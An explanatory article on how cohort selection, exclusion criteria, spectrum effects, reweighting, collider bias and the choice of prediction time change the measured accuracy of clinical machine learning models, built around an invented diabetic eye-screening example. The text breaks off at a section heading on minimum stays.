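# Cohort selection, exclusion criteria and valid inputs in clinical machine learning

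## Which patients a clinical model is built and tested on

Clinical machine learning models learn from patients' records, images or signals to estimate the probability that a new patient has a condition now (diagnostic models) or will develop one later (prognostic models). Doctors use these estimates to decide whom to refer, test, monitor or treat. Before a model is used, its developers choose the patients it learns from and the patients they test it on, which is called cohort selection. Exclusion criteria keep particular patients or records out of the data, and rules for valid inputs determine what the finished model will process in the clinic.

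The choice of patients matters because a model's measured accuracy may not hold for other patients. *Targeted validation* (Sperrin, Riley and colleagues, 2022) argues that a model can be called "valid" only for a stated population, such as adults with a certain disease, and a stated setting, such as a hospital or a general practice.

### Five groups of patients

The patients in a study can differ greatly from the patients in a clinic. In an invented example, developers build a model to screen adults with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness. The model takes a photograph of the retina and the patient's latest HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past two to three months. It returns the probability that the patient needs to see an eye specialist. The region has 20,000 adults with diabetes whom the screening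 service should invite. They are the target population, the patients the model is meant for.

| Group | Patients | Who dropped out at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | 20,000 | |
| Records available | 12,000 | 5,000 never came for a photograph; 3,000 went to clinics that store their images elsewhere |
| Eligible | 8,000 | 1,900 had photographs from an older camera; 900 had already had laser treatment; 600 had retinal damage from another cause; 600 were over 80 |
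| Analysed | 6,600 | 1,000 had no agreed diagnosis; 400 had no HbA1c result |
| Inputs accepted by the finished model | 6,000 | 600 had photographs too dark or blurred for the model's quality check |

The eligibility criteria are the inclusion and exclusion rules that select 8,000 patients from the 12,000 records. The cohort is the group that remains for training and testing after every selection step, here 6,600 people. OHDSI, a network for research on health records, instead uses "cohort" for everyone who satisfies the inclusion criteria, which here would be the 8,000.

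Only three in ten of the target population reach the bottom row of the table above, and the largest loss, the 8,000 people without records, happened before anyone had written a criterion. A flow diagram that starts from the hospital's archive would omit them, though people who skip eye screening may well differ from people who attend. Epidemiologists call it selection bias when a sample fails to represent the target population and a systematic error follows. Ellen, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) add in *Equiflow* that the usual flow diagrams give the number of patients at each step but not how the mix of patients changes. The table has the same weakness, since it does not show whether the 400 people without a blood result were older, poorer or sicker than the rest.

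The rows are also less neatly nested than they look. In practice, the model is used on the 20,000, not just the 6,600. A patient with old laser scars and a sharp photograph will pass the quality check, and the model will return a probability, although the developers removed all such patients from the data. A study's eligibility criteria have no effect in the clinic unless somebody builds them into the product or its instructions.

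### What the accuracy figures measure

The developers divide the 6,600 patients into a training set of 4,400, from which the model learns, and a test set of 2,200, which they hold back. No patient may appear in both. Testing on held-back patients from the same source is one form of internal validation. External validation means testing the finished model, unchanged, on patients from another place, period or setting. In machine learning, "validation data" can mean either the data for tuning a model or the data for judging it, an ambiguity that Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) warn about in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, their guidance on reporting prediction models.

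An external dataset has its own entry rules, so it is not necessarily a better guide to the target population. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of UK Biobank, a large British research collection restricted to people aged 40 to 69. Testing a model on it does not show how the model performs in younger or older people.

The developers score the model by comparing its answers with a reference standard, which here is the diagnostic grade that two eye specialists agreed on. The model returns a probability, so the clinic must also choose a threshold above which it refers the patient. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary referrals for each necessary one.

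The model accepts the photographs of 2,000 of the 2,200 test patients, and 200 of those 2,000 need a specialist. If it flags 180 of the 200, its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it flags, is 90%. If it also clears 1,710 of the other 1,800, its specificity, the share of people without the disease whom it clears, is 95%. It then flags 270 people in total, 180 of them correctly, so its positive predictive value is 180 out of 270, or two thirds.

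Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, explain that doctors should distinguish sensitivity and specificity from positive predictive value, because the first two are conditional on the true diagnosis, which nobody knows at the time of the prediction, while the third is conditional on the model's answer, which the doctor has. All three figures are calculated from 2,000 people and exclude the 200 whose photographs were rejected. Readers learn about those 200 only if the developers also report coverage, the share of presented patients for whom the model gives an answer (91% here).

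Two further measures use the probabilities directly, without a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model ranks patients. An AUROC of 0.8 means that the model gives a random patient with the disease a higher probability than a random patient without it 80% of the time. Random ranking gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Whether 0.8 is good depends on the field. Riley and colleagues note that 0.6 might count as high where prediction is hard. Van Calster and colleagues argue that no AUROC value makes a model useful, because AUROC does not account for the consequences of missed cases and false alarms.

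Calibration is the agreement between predicted and observed risk. Among patients given a 20% probability by a well-calibrated model, about 20 in 100 have the disease. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, but a clinic that refers patients above a 10% threshold would then refer nobody. All these measures can also shift with the mix of mild, severe, typical and atypical cases, which is called the spectrum effect.

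### Exclusion by design, at analysis and in use

People use the word "exclusion" for three different events, and all three occur in the screening example. The developers excluded 4,000 people by design when they wrote the eligibility criteria. At analysis, they dropped another 1,400 who met every criterion but lacked a diagnosis or a blood result. The quality check then rejected 600 inputs. In the study these rejections only change a count, but in the clinic somebody has to take another photograph or send the patient to a specialist.

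Collins and colleagues ask developers to report separately the eligibility criteria, the reasons for omitting any data, the flow of participants through the study, and how users should handle poor or missing inputs once the model is in use.

Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues (2020), in *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*, draw a similar line for randomised trials between criteria for participants and criteria for input data. Their example is a patient who can lie flat for a CT scan, and so qualifies for the trial, but whose scan is too poor for the AI system. The trial report should list that as an input-data exclusion. If the trial team takes the scan after randomising patients, a rejected scan removes the patient from the analysis, not from enrolment. Liu and colleagues also want the report to describe what then happened to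 the patient's care.

The distinction matters in practice because developers can remove the same photograph at any of the three points. If they had made "adequate image quality" an eligibility criterion, blurred photographs would have been excluded before the study began, and the model would seem to give an answer for every patient. If they then released it without a quality check, it would return a probability for each of the clinic's blurred photographs, even though the test had included none.

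### Errors, extremes, rare patients and unreadable inputs

Developers often delete odd records together under a single label such as "outliers". In the screening example, that label could cover at least four different kinds of record.

Some implausible values are recording errors. For example, a patient's file may give an HbA1c of 75%, which is not credible. Laboratories report HbA1c in either percent or millimoles per mole, and 75 mmol/mol is about 9%, so somebody probably entered the right number in the wrong field. Since the patient is ordinary and only the value is wrong, the developers should correct it from the laboratory's original record if they can, and otherwise treat it as missing.

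Another patient has a real HbA1c of 16%. Their diabetes is dangerously out of control, so they are more likely than most to need the eye examination, and deleting their record would remove the kind of patient the service exists for. Both 75% and 16% are outliers, values far from the rest, and a statistical rule that cuts off the top of the range would remove both. Somebody has to check the source to tell them apart.

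An edge case is a real patient of a kind that is rare in the development data or absent from it. Such a patient may have no unusual measurements. For example, someone with albinism has little pigment in the retina, so their retinal photograph looks much paler than others, even though it is sharp and correctly exposed and their blood result is normal. Because there is no error to correct, developers can look for more such patients, report results for them separately if there are enough, or state that they have no evidence of how the model performs on them.

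An unreadable, or ungradable, input is an image too poor to grade. A cataract, a clouding of the lens, can blur a retinal photograph until neither the model nor a specialist can grade it. The patient should then be photographed again or examined directly, and should still be counted. Unreadable images are rarely spread evenly across patients. Cataracts become more common with age, so a quality check that looks neutral will turn away older patients more often than younger ones.

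### Good reasons and convenient ones

Some exclusions are justified. For safety, a study that widens pupils with eye drops should leave out people in whom the drops could set off acute glaucoma. A prediction would be meaningless for some patients, such as the 900 laser-treated patients, who already have a diagnosis and a specialist. Others have a different disease process, such as a blocked vein in the retina, which can cause bleeding that resembles diabetic damage but needs different treatment. Patients without a reliable reference standard can also be left out, because nobody could tell whether the model was right about them.

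A useful check on any of these exclusions is whether the clinic could apply the same rule to a patient at the index time, when the model makes its prediction. Staff can ask about earlier laser treatment and send those patients elsewhere, so the developers can exclude them from both the target population and the cohort, and the accuracy figure still matches the intended patients. But nobody can know in advance that two specialists would disagree about a photograph. Patients excluded because their photographs lack an agreed label will therefore still arrive in the clinic, and the model will make predictions for them. They are also likely to include many of the difficult cases. Excluding them is a defensible way to compute an accuracy figure, but the figure then applies to patients on whom specialists agree.

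Some selection criteria are chosen for convenience. In *Does Cohort Selection Affect Machine Learning from Clinical Data?*, Haghighathoseini, Wojtusiak and colleagues selected hospital records of COVID-19 patients who were at least 18 and were diagnosed within a set range of dates. They acknowledge that they had no specific clinical justification for the date range or for setting the minimum age at 18 rather than, say, 21. Ellen and colleagues mention language requirements, which make it easier to communicate with participants, and upper age limits, which researchers often set out of concern about patients' other illnesses. The cut-off at 80 in the screening example is also a matter of convenience. Whether the same is true of excluding the older camera's photographs depends on how many clinics still use it. If every clinic has replaced it, nothing is lost, but if a fifth still use it, the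 developers have excluded a fifth of the clinics to get a tidier dataset.

Researchers can also narrow a cohort deliberately. *Towards artificial intelligence-based disease prediction algorithms* acknowledges that restricting a model to people already at elevated risk may improve some measures of its performance while overlooking high-risk patients who do not meet the criteria. This tradeoff is reasonable for a specialist clinic but not for a screening service.

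*Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a reporting guideline for orthopaedic research, lists the usual purposes of exclusion as reducing heterogeneity, avoiding confounders (outside factors that distort an association) and ensuring data quality. Reducing heterogeneity makes sense in a study of causes but is a doubtful aim for a model that will have to serve whoever comes for care. The same guideline treats the inclusion criteria as defining the target population, whereas Sperrin and colleagues want developers to name the population and setting first and then look for matching data. That order seems safer. If the developers of the eye model based their target population on their own criteria, the over-80s would be missing from both the cohort and the target population, and comparing the two would not reveal the omission.

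## How selection changes a performance figure

A model's sensitivity is an average over the kinds of diseased patient in the test set, weighted by how common each kind is there. A clinic with a different mix of patients will see a different sensitivity, even if the model does exactly as well on each kind as it did in the test.

Suppose the eye-screening model flags 95% of patients with typical-looking diabetic damage and 60% of those with an atypical form, such as damage near the edge of the retina, which a standard photograph barely covers. A new test set contains 400 patients who need a specialist, but only 20 have atypical damage. The two graders often disagreed about photographs of atypical damage, and the developers dropped every photograph without an agreed grade. In the clinics, a quarter of the patients who need a specialist have atypical damage.

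| | Typical cases flagged | Atypical cases flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 361 of 380 | 12 of 20 | 373 of 400 (93.3%) |
| Clinics | 285 of 300 | 60 of 100 | 345 of 400 (86.3%) |

The seven-point drop in sensitivity roughly doubles the number of missed patients, from 27 to 55 in every 400. The drop is the product of two differences. The model's sensitivity is 35 points lower on atypical cases than on typical ones, and the share of atypical cases rises by 20 points (0.35 × 0.20 = 0.07). If either difference had been zero, excluding those photographs would not have changed the sensitivity.

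Specificity is likewise an average over the kinds of people who do not have the disease. The developers in the example left out people over 80, many of whom have drusen, pale deposits in the retina that can resemble diabetic damage. If a tenth of the people without the disease at the clinics have drusen, and the model wrongly flags 20% of them but 5% of the others, specificity falls from 95% to 93.5% and false alarms rise by 30%.

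### When a whole group is missing

If the developers had dropped every atypical case, the test set would have given a sensitivity of 95% and no information about a quarter of the patients who need a specialist. Overall sensitivity in the clinics could then be anywhere from 71.3%, if the model found none of that quarter, to 96.3%, if it found all of them, so the reported 95% would be close to the best case.

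The range is 25 points wide because the missing group makes up 25% of the diseased patients. Testing the model on another 10,000 typical patients would not narrow it. Manski and Molinari (2020) faced the same problem in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, because early in the pandemic most people had not been tested and nobody knew how many of the untested had the virus. They combined the data with explicit assumptions to bound the infection rate.

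If atypical cases are no easier to detect than typical ones, which seems a safe assumption, the top of the range falls to 95%. No comparable assumption raises the bottom, so someone has to collect photographs of atypical cases to raise it.

### The spectrum effect

Researchers noticed this problem in ordinary diagnostic tests decades before anyone built the models discussed here. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, warned that a study with too narrow a range of diseased and non-diseased patients can make a test look better than it is at both confirming and ruling out a disease. Their examples were carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood protein that doctors hoped would reveal cancer, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test, which uses a dye to look for signs of infection in white blood cells. Early optimism about both tests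 gave way to disillusionment, which a broader choice of patients might have prevented.

Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain why a test's performance changes with the patients selected. Many diseases are a matter of degree, with a cut-off that separates the sick from the well. For example, doctors diagnose diabetes when fasting blood glucose reaches 7.0 mmol/L. Every measurement has some error, so a patient whose true value is 7.1 may easily test below the cut-off, while a patient at 12 almost never will. Sensitivity therefore depends on what proportion of the diseased patients have true values just above the cut-off.

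One simulation lowered the average value in the population while keeping the cut-off and the measurement error fixed, which made the disease rarer. Sensitivity fell because most of the remaining diseased patients were only just past the cut-off, and specificity rose because most healthy people were now far from it. Both figures varied by about 30% across the simulated populations. Roughly the same thing happens when a test developed on hospital patients is used in general practice.

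In a second simulation, diseased and healthy people formed two distinct clusters. Such data can arise when researchers take patients from a hospital and healthy controls from the community. In both simulations 20% of people were diseased, but sensitivity rose from 85% in the first to 98% in the second, and specificity rose from 95% to 99%.

Usher-Smith and colleagues also describe a family doctor who is considering a new test for bacterial infection. One study, which compared patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with patients from an orthopaedic clinic, reported 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. Another, in the general population, reported 72% and 92%. About 100 in every 1,000 of the doctor's patients with symptoms have a bacterial infection. On the first study's figures, the test would flag 97 of those 100 and 27 patients without an infection, so a positive result would be right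 78% of the time. On the second study's figures, it would flag 72 patients with an infection and 72 without, so a positive result would be right half the time. Both calculations use the correct prevalence, so adjusting for prevalence does not remove the problem.

Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, checked several COVID-19 antibody tests against a laboratory measure of whether a person's blood could neutralise the virus, using 856 people from a random sample of residents of one German district. When they removed the 241 people with intermediate results, the sensitivity of the four main tests rose by between 2 and almost 10 percentage points, and one test reached 100%. The higher figures closely matched those the manufacturers had published. The researchers fixed the removal rule in advance and ran the analysis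 only once, so they did not choose the rule to produce a dramatic result. A machine learning model's measured performance will rise in the same way if its developers remove borderline cases from the test set.

The size of this effect varies. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which sensitivity or specificity varied significantly with prevalence in about one in three. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a large effect in a meta-analysis of MRI scans for ruptured breast implants, where accuracy was 14 times higher in studies of patients with symptoms. This must be a ratio measure, because a percentage could not rise that much.

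Many authors say "spectrum bias", but Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect" because accuracy really does vary between groups of patients. A sensitivity of 98% measured in clear-cut cases can be correct for those cases, and the error is applying it to other patients. *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* recounts that some researchers have called accuracy "unpredictable". One proposal was to report the probability of disease after a test result instead, but that probability depends on the mix of patients too, and on prevalence.

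### Reweighting the cohort

Developers who know how the mix differs can correct for it. S is 1 for patients in the target population who are in the cohort and 0 for the rest. The loss is any score of how wrong the model is about a patient, such as 1 for a missed case and 0 for a detected one. The cohort loss is the average among patients with S = 1, and the target loss is the average over the whole target population. In the example above, the cohort loss is 27 out of 400, or 6.75%, and the target loss is 55 out of 400, or 13.75%.

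The usual correction is inverse-probability weighting, which gives each patient in the cohort this weight:

weight = P(S = 1) ÷ P(S = 1, given the patient's characteristics)

Suppose the cohort included 38% of the typical cases in the target population but only 6% of the atypical ones, or 30% of all cases. Each typical case then gets a weight of 30 ÷ 38, or 0.79, and each atypical case gets 30 ÷ 6, or 5. The model missed 19 typical and 8 atypical cases in the test set. After weighting, these count as 15 and 40, for a total of 55 misses, which is what the clinics would see.

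Reweighting works because the loss in the target population is the sum, over kinds of patient, of each kind's share of that population times its average loss. The developers cannot measure the loss for patients outside the cohort, so they substitute the loss for patients of the same kind inside it. The weights then replace each kind's share of the cohort with its share of the target population.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. The standard measure of this loss is the design effect, the factor by which uneven weights reduce the effective sample size. Here it is 1.84, so the 400 weighted patients carry about as much information as 217 unweighted ones. The sensitivity estimate for atypical cases also still rests on 12 detections out of 20, which is compatible with a true sensitivity of about 39% to 78%. That uncertainty alone puts the sensitivity in the clinics between 81% and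 91%.

Weights are most trustworthy when researchers chose the sample themselves, because they know each person's chance of being included. Einhauser and colleagues included nearly everyone with a positive antibody result but only 426 of about 3,750 people without one, so each negative person in the sample represented roughly nine. Developers using a hospital archive have to estimate the probabilities of inclusion by comparing the cohort with data on people outside it.

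If those data come from a separate sample of the target population, the weight becomes the odds of belonging to that sample rather than to the cohort, as in *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (2021). The method needs no outcomes from the target population. It also gives a valid estimate of a model's error when the model is misspecified, as most are to some degree.

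### What the weights assume

Weighting assumes that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, selection is unrelated to how well the model performs. The eye example probably violates this assumption. The developers kept the atypical photographs on which the graders agreed, which were presumably clearer. If the model finds 60% of the cases in these photographs but only 40% of the atypical cases the developers dropped, its true sensitivity in the clinics is about 82%, but weighting by "typical" and "atypical" would still give 86.3%.

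Delord (2026), in *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability*, shows when selection distorts the risk that a model predicts. Patients with the same inputs have the same risk inside and outside the cohort if selection depends only on the model's inputs, but not if it also depends on other signs of the disease.

Delord's example is lactate, a blood marker of poor circulation that intensive care doctors measure when they suspect trouble. They measured it within the first day in about half of 11,362 intensive care stays. Delord trained a model that did not use lactate on the patients who had a measurement, then applied it to those who did not. It predicted that 12.3% of them would die in hospital, but 10.3% did. Measurement was linked to factors the model did not include, such as whether a patient was on a ventilator. In Delord's simulations, selection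 that depended only on the model's inputs produced no such error, while selection through other factors produced an error of about five percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome.

Selection of this kind can change sensitivity even when the model's predicted risks stay correct. If the model's inputs fully captured what makes a case atypical, its predicted risks could still be correct in the clinics, but sensitivity would drop because a larger share of the diseased patients would fall below the referral threshold.

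The other main assumption is overlap, also called common support. Every kind of patient in the target population must have some chance of entering the cohort. If atypical cases have no chance, the formula for their weight divides by zero, and the cohort contains no atypical patients to apply a weight to. If the cohort has 380 typical patients and the model detects 95% of them, giving them all more weight still produces 95%. No weighting method can fix this, because weights only change how much each patient already in the cohort counts.

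Having almost no overlap is nearly as bad as having none. If only one of the 400 patients were atypical, that patient would have a weight of 100. The estimated sensitivity would be about 96% if the model detected that patient and 71% if it did not, which is the same range the developers faced with no atypical patients.

### A worst-case bound

Developers rarely know everything that influenced selection or have full records of the target population. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, propose using more limited data to calculate how high the loss in the target population could be.

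Their method takes two things from the target population. One is a set of individual records of at least one variable that influences selection, such as age or income, which a census or registry might supply. The other is the mean and variance of every other variable that might matter. The developers do not need the model's inputs or the outcomes for individual people in the target population. The formula is:

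target loss ≤ cohort average of (w × φ × loss)

The factor w is the ordinary weight for the known selection variables. If people over 70 make up 20% of the target population and 10% of the cohort, each person over 70 in the cohort gets a w of 2.

The factor φ accounts for the hidden selection variables, which are not recorded for individuals in the target population. The method splits the cohort into groups by these variables and, for each patient, finds the group in which that patient's combination of inputs and outcome is most common. It then divides the combination's frequency in that group by its frequency in the whole cohort. Both frequencies are calculated among patients with the same values of the known variables.

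The proof starts from an exact formula for the target loss, which is the cohort average of the loss multiplied by a ratio. The ratio is the frequency of each combination in the target population divided by its frequency in the cohort. The numerator is unknown, but it is an average over the hidden groups, so it cannot exceed the largest of the groups' values. Replacing it with that value therefore gives a number at least as high as the true target loss, provided that the loss is never negative. The proof uses the cohort's frequencies within each group in place of the target's, so it needs the same two assumptions as weighting.

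In the eye example, let the hidden variable be whether a case is atypical, and ignore w. The model misses 5% of typical cases, 40% of atypical cases and 6.75% of the cohort. For a missed patient, φ is therefore 40 ÷ 6.75, or about 5.9, and the bound on the miss rate is 40%, the rate if every patient in the clinics were atypical. The true miss rate there was 13.75%, so the bound holds but is very loose. If we knew that 25% of clinic cases were atypical, we could calculate the true rate directly. The bound is meant for harder situations, where the separate averages of several variables are known but their combinations are not.

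With more than two outcomes, the bound can be even looser, because it uses the worst group separately for each combination of inputs and outcome. The result may not correspond to any population that could exist.

The developers also have to work out which variables are hidden causes of selection. The method looks for variables it must reweight to make the cohort's averages match the target's, and keeps those whose effect is clearly different from zero when it resamples the data. It scored 0.84 out of 1 for identifying the right variables on synthetic data and 0.81 on patient data.

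Liu, Wang and Altman tested the bound on fully synthetic data and on records from All of Us, a US research programme with more than 600,000 participants. They used 255,612 of these participants as the target population and simulated selection from them, so they knew the true target loss. They measured log loss, which is zero for perfect predictions and 0.69 for a model that always predicts 50%. The table shows how often each method's estimate was at or above the true loss, allowing for a small tolerance.

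| Data and form of selection | New bound | Weighting on known variables only | Best of the four comparison methods | Average overshoot of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, linear | 89% | 31% | 63% | 0.05 |
| Synthetic, nonlinear | 90% | 29% | 50% | 0.06 |
| All of Us, linear | 91% | 54% | 80% | 0.01 |
| All of Us, nonlinear | 97% | 82% | 82% | 0.06 |

The comparison somewhat favors the bound, because the other methods try to estimate the loss itself, and even an accurate estimate would fall below the true loss about half the time. Their average errors were smaller than the bound's, at 0.03 or less, but they tended to underestimate the loss, which is the dangerous direction. The bound's overshoot is also large relative to the effect it is meant to detect. The experiments included only prediction tasks in which selection raised the loss by at least 0.03, and the average overshoot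 in the nonlinear tests was about twice that. A low bound is therefore reassuring if the assumptions hold, but the true loss may be low even when the bound is high.

The most realistic test used MIMIC-IV, a database of more than 200,000 patients from one Boston hospital, as the cohort and All of Us as the target, so the selection was not simulated. For models of high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, the true loss was at least 0.03 higher in All of Us, and the bound was close to the true gap in both cases. The test covered only these two tasks, which Liu, Wang and Altman chose because the gap was large.

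A third task, predicting death within eight hours, had no true figure for comparison. The general public also seems the wrong target population for that model, because a hospital would use it on its own inpatients. All of Us is a recruited sample, so a bound that holds for it may not hold for the United States. Salvatore, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *To weight or not to weight?*, studied how weighting All of Us and two other biobanks changes the results of common analyses.

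The method fails most seriously when there is no overlap, as would happen if the developers of the eye model had dropped every atypical case. The cohort would then contain only one group, φ would be 1, and the method would give an upper bound of 5% on the miss rate, although the true rate would still be 13.75%. The method also cannot find a cause of selection that is missing from the cohort's records, as the graders' disagreement would be if the developers had not noted it.

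Small samples and strong selection can push the bound below the true loss, because some combinations of characteristics then disappear from the data. Liu, Wang and Altman suggest checking the design effect and, for a cautious user, treating values well below 10 as acceptable. In synthetic tests with only 1,000 records from the target population, the design effect averaged 50 or more, although the bound mostly still held. Continuous variables are also a problem. When the selection variables followed a normal distribution, the bound underestimated the loss about as much as the comparison methods did. The formula covers measures that average a loss over patients, so AUROC, which compares pairs of patients, would need a different bound.

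### How selection creates false associations

Selection can also change what a model learns. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, define a collider as a variable that two other variables influence. Inclusion in a dataset is often a collider. For example, if a school admits children who are good at either sport or academic work, the two talents will be negatively related among its pupils even if they are unrelated among children in general, because a pupil who is weak at one must have been admitted for the other.

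Their medical example is early COVID-19 testing in the UK, simplified so that only health workers and people with severe symptoms get a test. Suppose 200 of 1,000 infected health workers become severely ill, as do 900 of 9,000 other infected people. Health workers then have twice the risk, 20% against 10%. The testing data include all 1,000 health workers but only the 900 severely ill people from the other group. In those data, 20% of health workers and everyone else have severe illness, so a model trained on the testing data would treat being a health worker as strongly protective.

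Something similar may have happened with ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood pressure drug. Among users of a UK symptom-tracking app, people on these drugs were twice as likely to report COVID-19 symptoms, even after adjustment for age, weight and other illnesses. Among users who had been tested, the drugs looked mildly protective. The researchers found that uneven participation in the app was enough to explain the original association.

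*Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale* (2023) proves that the distortion disappears if the effects of the two influences on the chance of selection multiply. Suppose the chance of being tested is 1% for a mildly ill member of the public, 3% for a mildly ill health worker, 10% for a severely ill member of the public, and 30% for a severely ill health worker. If the odds of severe illness among all infected people are 2.25 times as high for health workers as for others, they are also 2.25 times as high in the tested group. A model fitted to the tested group would still overestimate the risk for infected people in general, because 53% of the tested people who are not health workers are severely ill, against 10% of all infected people who are not health workers.

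Collider bias matters less for prediction than for research into causes, provided the model is used on patients selected in the same way. Griffith and colleagues note that a model trained on people tested for COVID-19 in London could work well on people tested in the North East of England if the rules for testing were similar. It would do worse on untested people.

Routine care can create the same problem without anyone choosing a cohort. In *Selection and Collider Restriction Bias Due to Predictor Availability in Prognostic Models* (2026), Delord discusses the Kidney Failure Risk Equation, which predicts kidney failure in people with chronic kidney disease. Its usual version needs a urine albumin test, and in the UK fewer than 25% of eligible patients had one within a year. Doctors order it when a blood test shows declining kidney function or when a patient's symptoms or diabetes worry them.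 These factors influence who has a complete record, so studies restricted to complete records can distort the associations between all the predictors and the outcome. Delord sees this as a reason to consider simpler models. The kidney equation already has a version that uses only age, sex and the blood test.

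## Choosing the moment of prediction

The eye-screening model has an obvious index time, because it makes its prediction as soon as the clinic has the patient's photograph and blood result. During a hospital stay, a model could predict at any of hundreds of moments. The moment developers choose determines which patients are included, since some will already have died or gone home, and how much data the model has about the rest.

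### One hospital stay on a timeline

Suppose a model runs once, 24 hours after admission, and estimates the risk that a ward patient will need intensive care. For a patient who arrives at 08:00 on Monday, the timeline looks like this:

| Time | Name | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 08:00 to Tuesday 08:00 | Observation window | The model's inputs come from this period |
| Tuesday 08:00 | Index time | The model makes its prediction |
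| Tuesday 08:00 to 14:00 | Gap | Staff have time to act; a transfer here comes too soon to count as the outcome |
| Tuesday 14:00 to Wednesday 14:00 | Prediction window | A transfer to intensive care here counts as the outcome |

The prediction horizon is the time from the index time to the end of the prediction window, here 30 hours. Terms vary between papers. Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021), in *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*, call the index time the "prediction time" and the gap the "lead window". They want developers to report all of these choices, because estimating every hour whether a patient will develop sepsis in the next 12 hours is a different task from estimating once whether the patient will develop it at any time during the stay.

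The observation window closes at the index time, and it includes only results that had reached the record by then. If a nurse takes blood at 07:30 on Tuesday and the laboratory reports the result at 08:40, a model making its prediction between those times could not have used it. Hospital coders usually assign diagnosis codes after discharge, so the codes for the current stay are usually unavailable too.

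Eligibility criteria have to respect the same limit. At 08:00 on Tuesday the staff know the patient's age and ward, and that the patient has been there for 24 hours. They do not know whether the patient will still be there on Wednesday, will die, or will ever come back to the hospital after discharge. A criterion that depends on any of these facts selects patients in a way that no clinic could copy. (A record with no admission time has no place on the timeline at all, which is a missing-data problem.)

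### Picking patients backwards from the outcome

The most direct way to break this rule is to start from what happened to each patient and then look back for a suitable moment to predict it. In a study posted in 2019, researchers at a New York hospital measured how this affects a model. Doctors often start palliative care, which aims at comfort rather than cure, only in a patient's last weeks or months, and the researchers wanted to identify, at admission, patients who would die within a year. The inputs were diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory tests from the year before admission and the first day in hospital. A death record or a discharge to a hospice counted as the outcome.

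They built two cohorts from 98,946 candidate admissions from 2013 to 2016. For the backwards cohort, they started from each patient's death, or from the last recorded contact if the patient had not died, and kept the one admission closest to a year before that date. They also required a year of previous records, a rule they copied from an earlier palliative care study. For the forwards cohort, they started from each admission and checked what happened in the following year.

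A random forest was trained on each cohort, and both models were tested on the same admissions from 2017, which stood in for real use.

| | Backwards from the outcome | Forwards from admission |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions kept, out of 98,946 | 23,579 | 92,148 |
| AUROC during development | 89.9% | 90.4% |
| AUROC on 2017 admissions | 83.2% | 88.3% |
| Precision-recall area during development | 41.0% | 48.7% |
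| Precision-recall area on 2017 admissions | 41.6% | 56.5% |

The development figures come from cross-validation, which means repeatedly training on four fifths of the training data and testing on the remaining fifth. Precision is positive predictive value and recall is sensitivity. The area under the precision-recall curve summarises the trade-off between them across thresholds. For a model that ranks patients at random, this area is about equal to the proportion of patients who have the outcome.

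During development, the two designs had almost the same AUROC, so developers who had only the backwards cohort would have expected about 90% and got 83%. The area under their precision-recall curve hardly changed. But when the researchers chose alert thresholds on test patients to reach target precisions from 20% to 90%, then applied them to the 2017 admissions, the backwards design's precision and recall both shifted sharply, in a direction that depended on the target. With the forwards design, the 2017 results were usually somewhat better than the test had suggested, which is safer than overestimating performance.

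Backwards selection kept one admission per patient, although 55% of the patients who died had been in hospital more than once, and it removed patients whose outcome was uncertain. It also made the survivors' data more recent, because deaths were spread fairly evenly over the four years while survivors' last contacts clustered near the end. A model could therefore learn to treat a recent change in the hospital's coding habits as a sign of survival.

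The experiment does not show how much each of these mattered. The forwards cohort was almost four times as large, and the researchers credit the extra admissions for the better results in 2017. Training a third model on 23,579 admissions drawn at random from the forwards cohort would have separated the effects of size and selection. The backwards test sets were also small, with 192 and 348 deaths.

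Lauritsen and colleagues found a larger effect in 19,976 admissions to a Danish hospital when predicting sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In one design, they made the prediction 12 hours before sepsis began, or at a random moment for patients who never had it. In another, they made a prediction every six hours throughout the stay, as a hospital could. The best AUROC was 0.906 in the first design and 0.756 in the second.

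The algorithm that scored highest of the five in the backwards design, at 0.906, scored lowest with regular predictions, at 0.566. A developer who used the backwards design to choose an algorithm would therefore have picked the worst one for the ward. The backwards model also treated high blood oxygen as a sign of sepsis, which is medically wrong.

Much of the difficulty comes from patients without the outcome, who have no onset to count back from. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026), researchers in Berlin tested a model's predictions six hours before sepsis onset, and first used the end of the stay as the reference point for patients who never had sepsis. Those patients are usually stable just before they leave, so the model easily identified them as low risk. When the researchers instead gave each one the onset time of a randomly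 chosen sepsis patient, AUROC fell by 0.14 on American intensive care data but hardly changed on their own German data, so the size of the error is hard to guess in advance.

### Requiring a minimum stay

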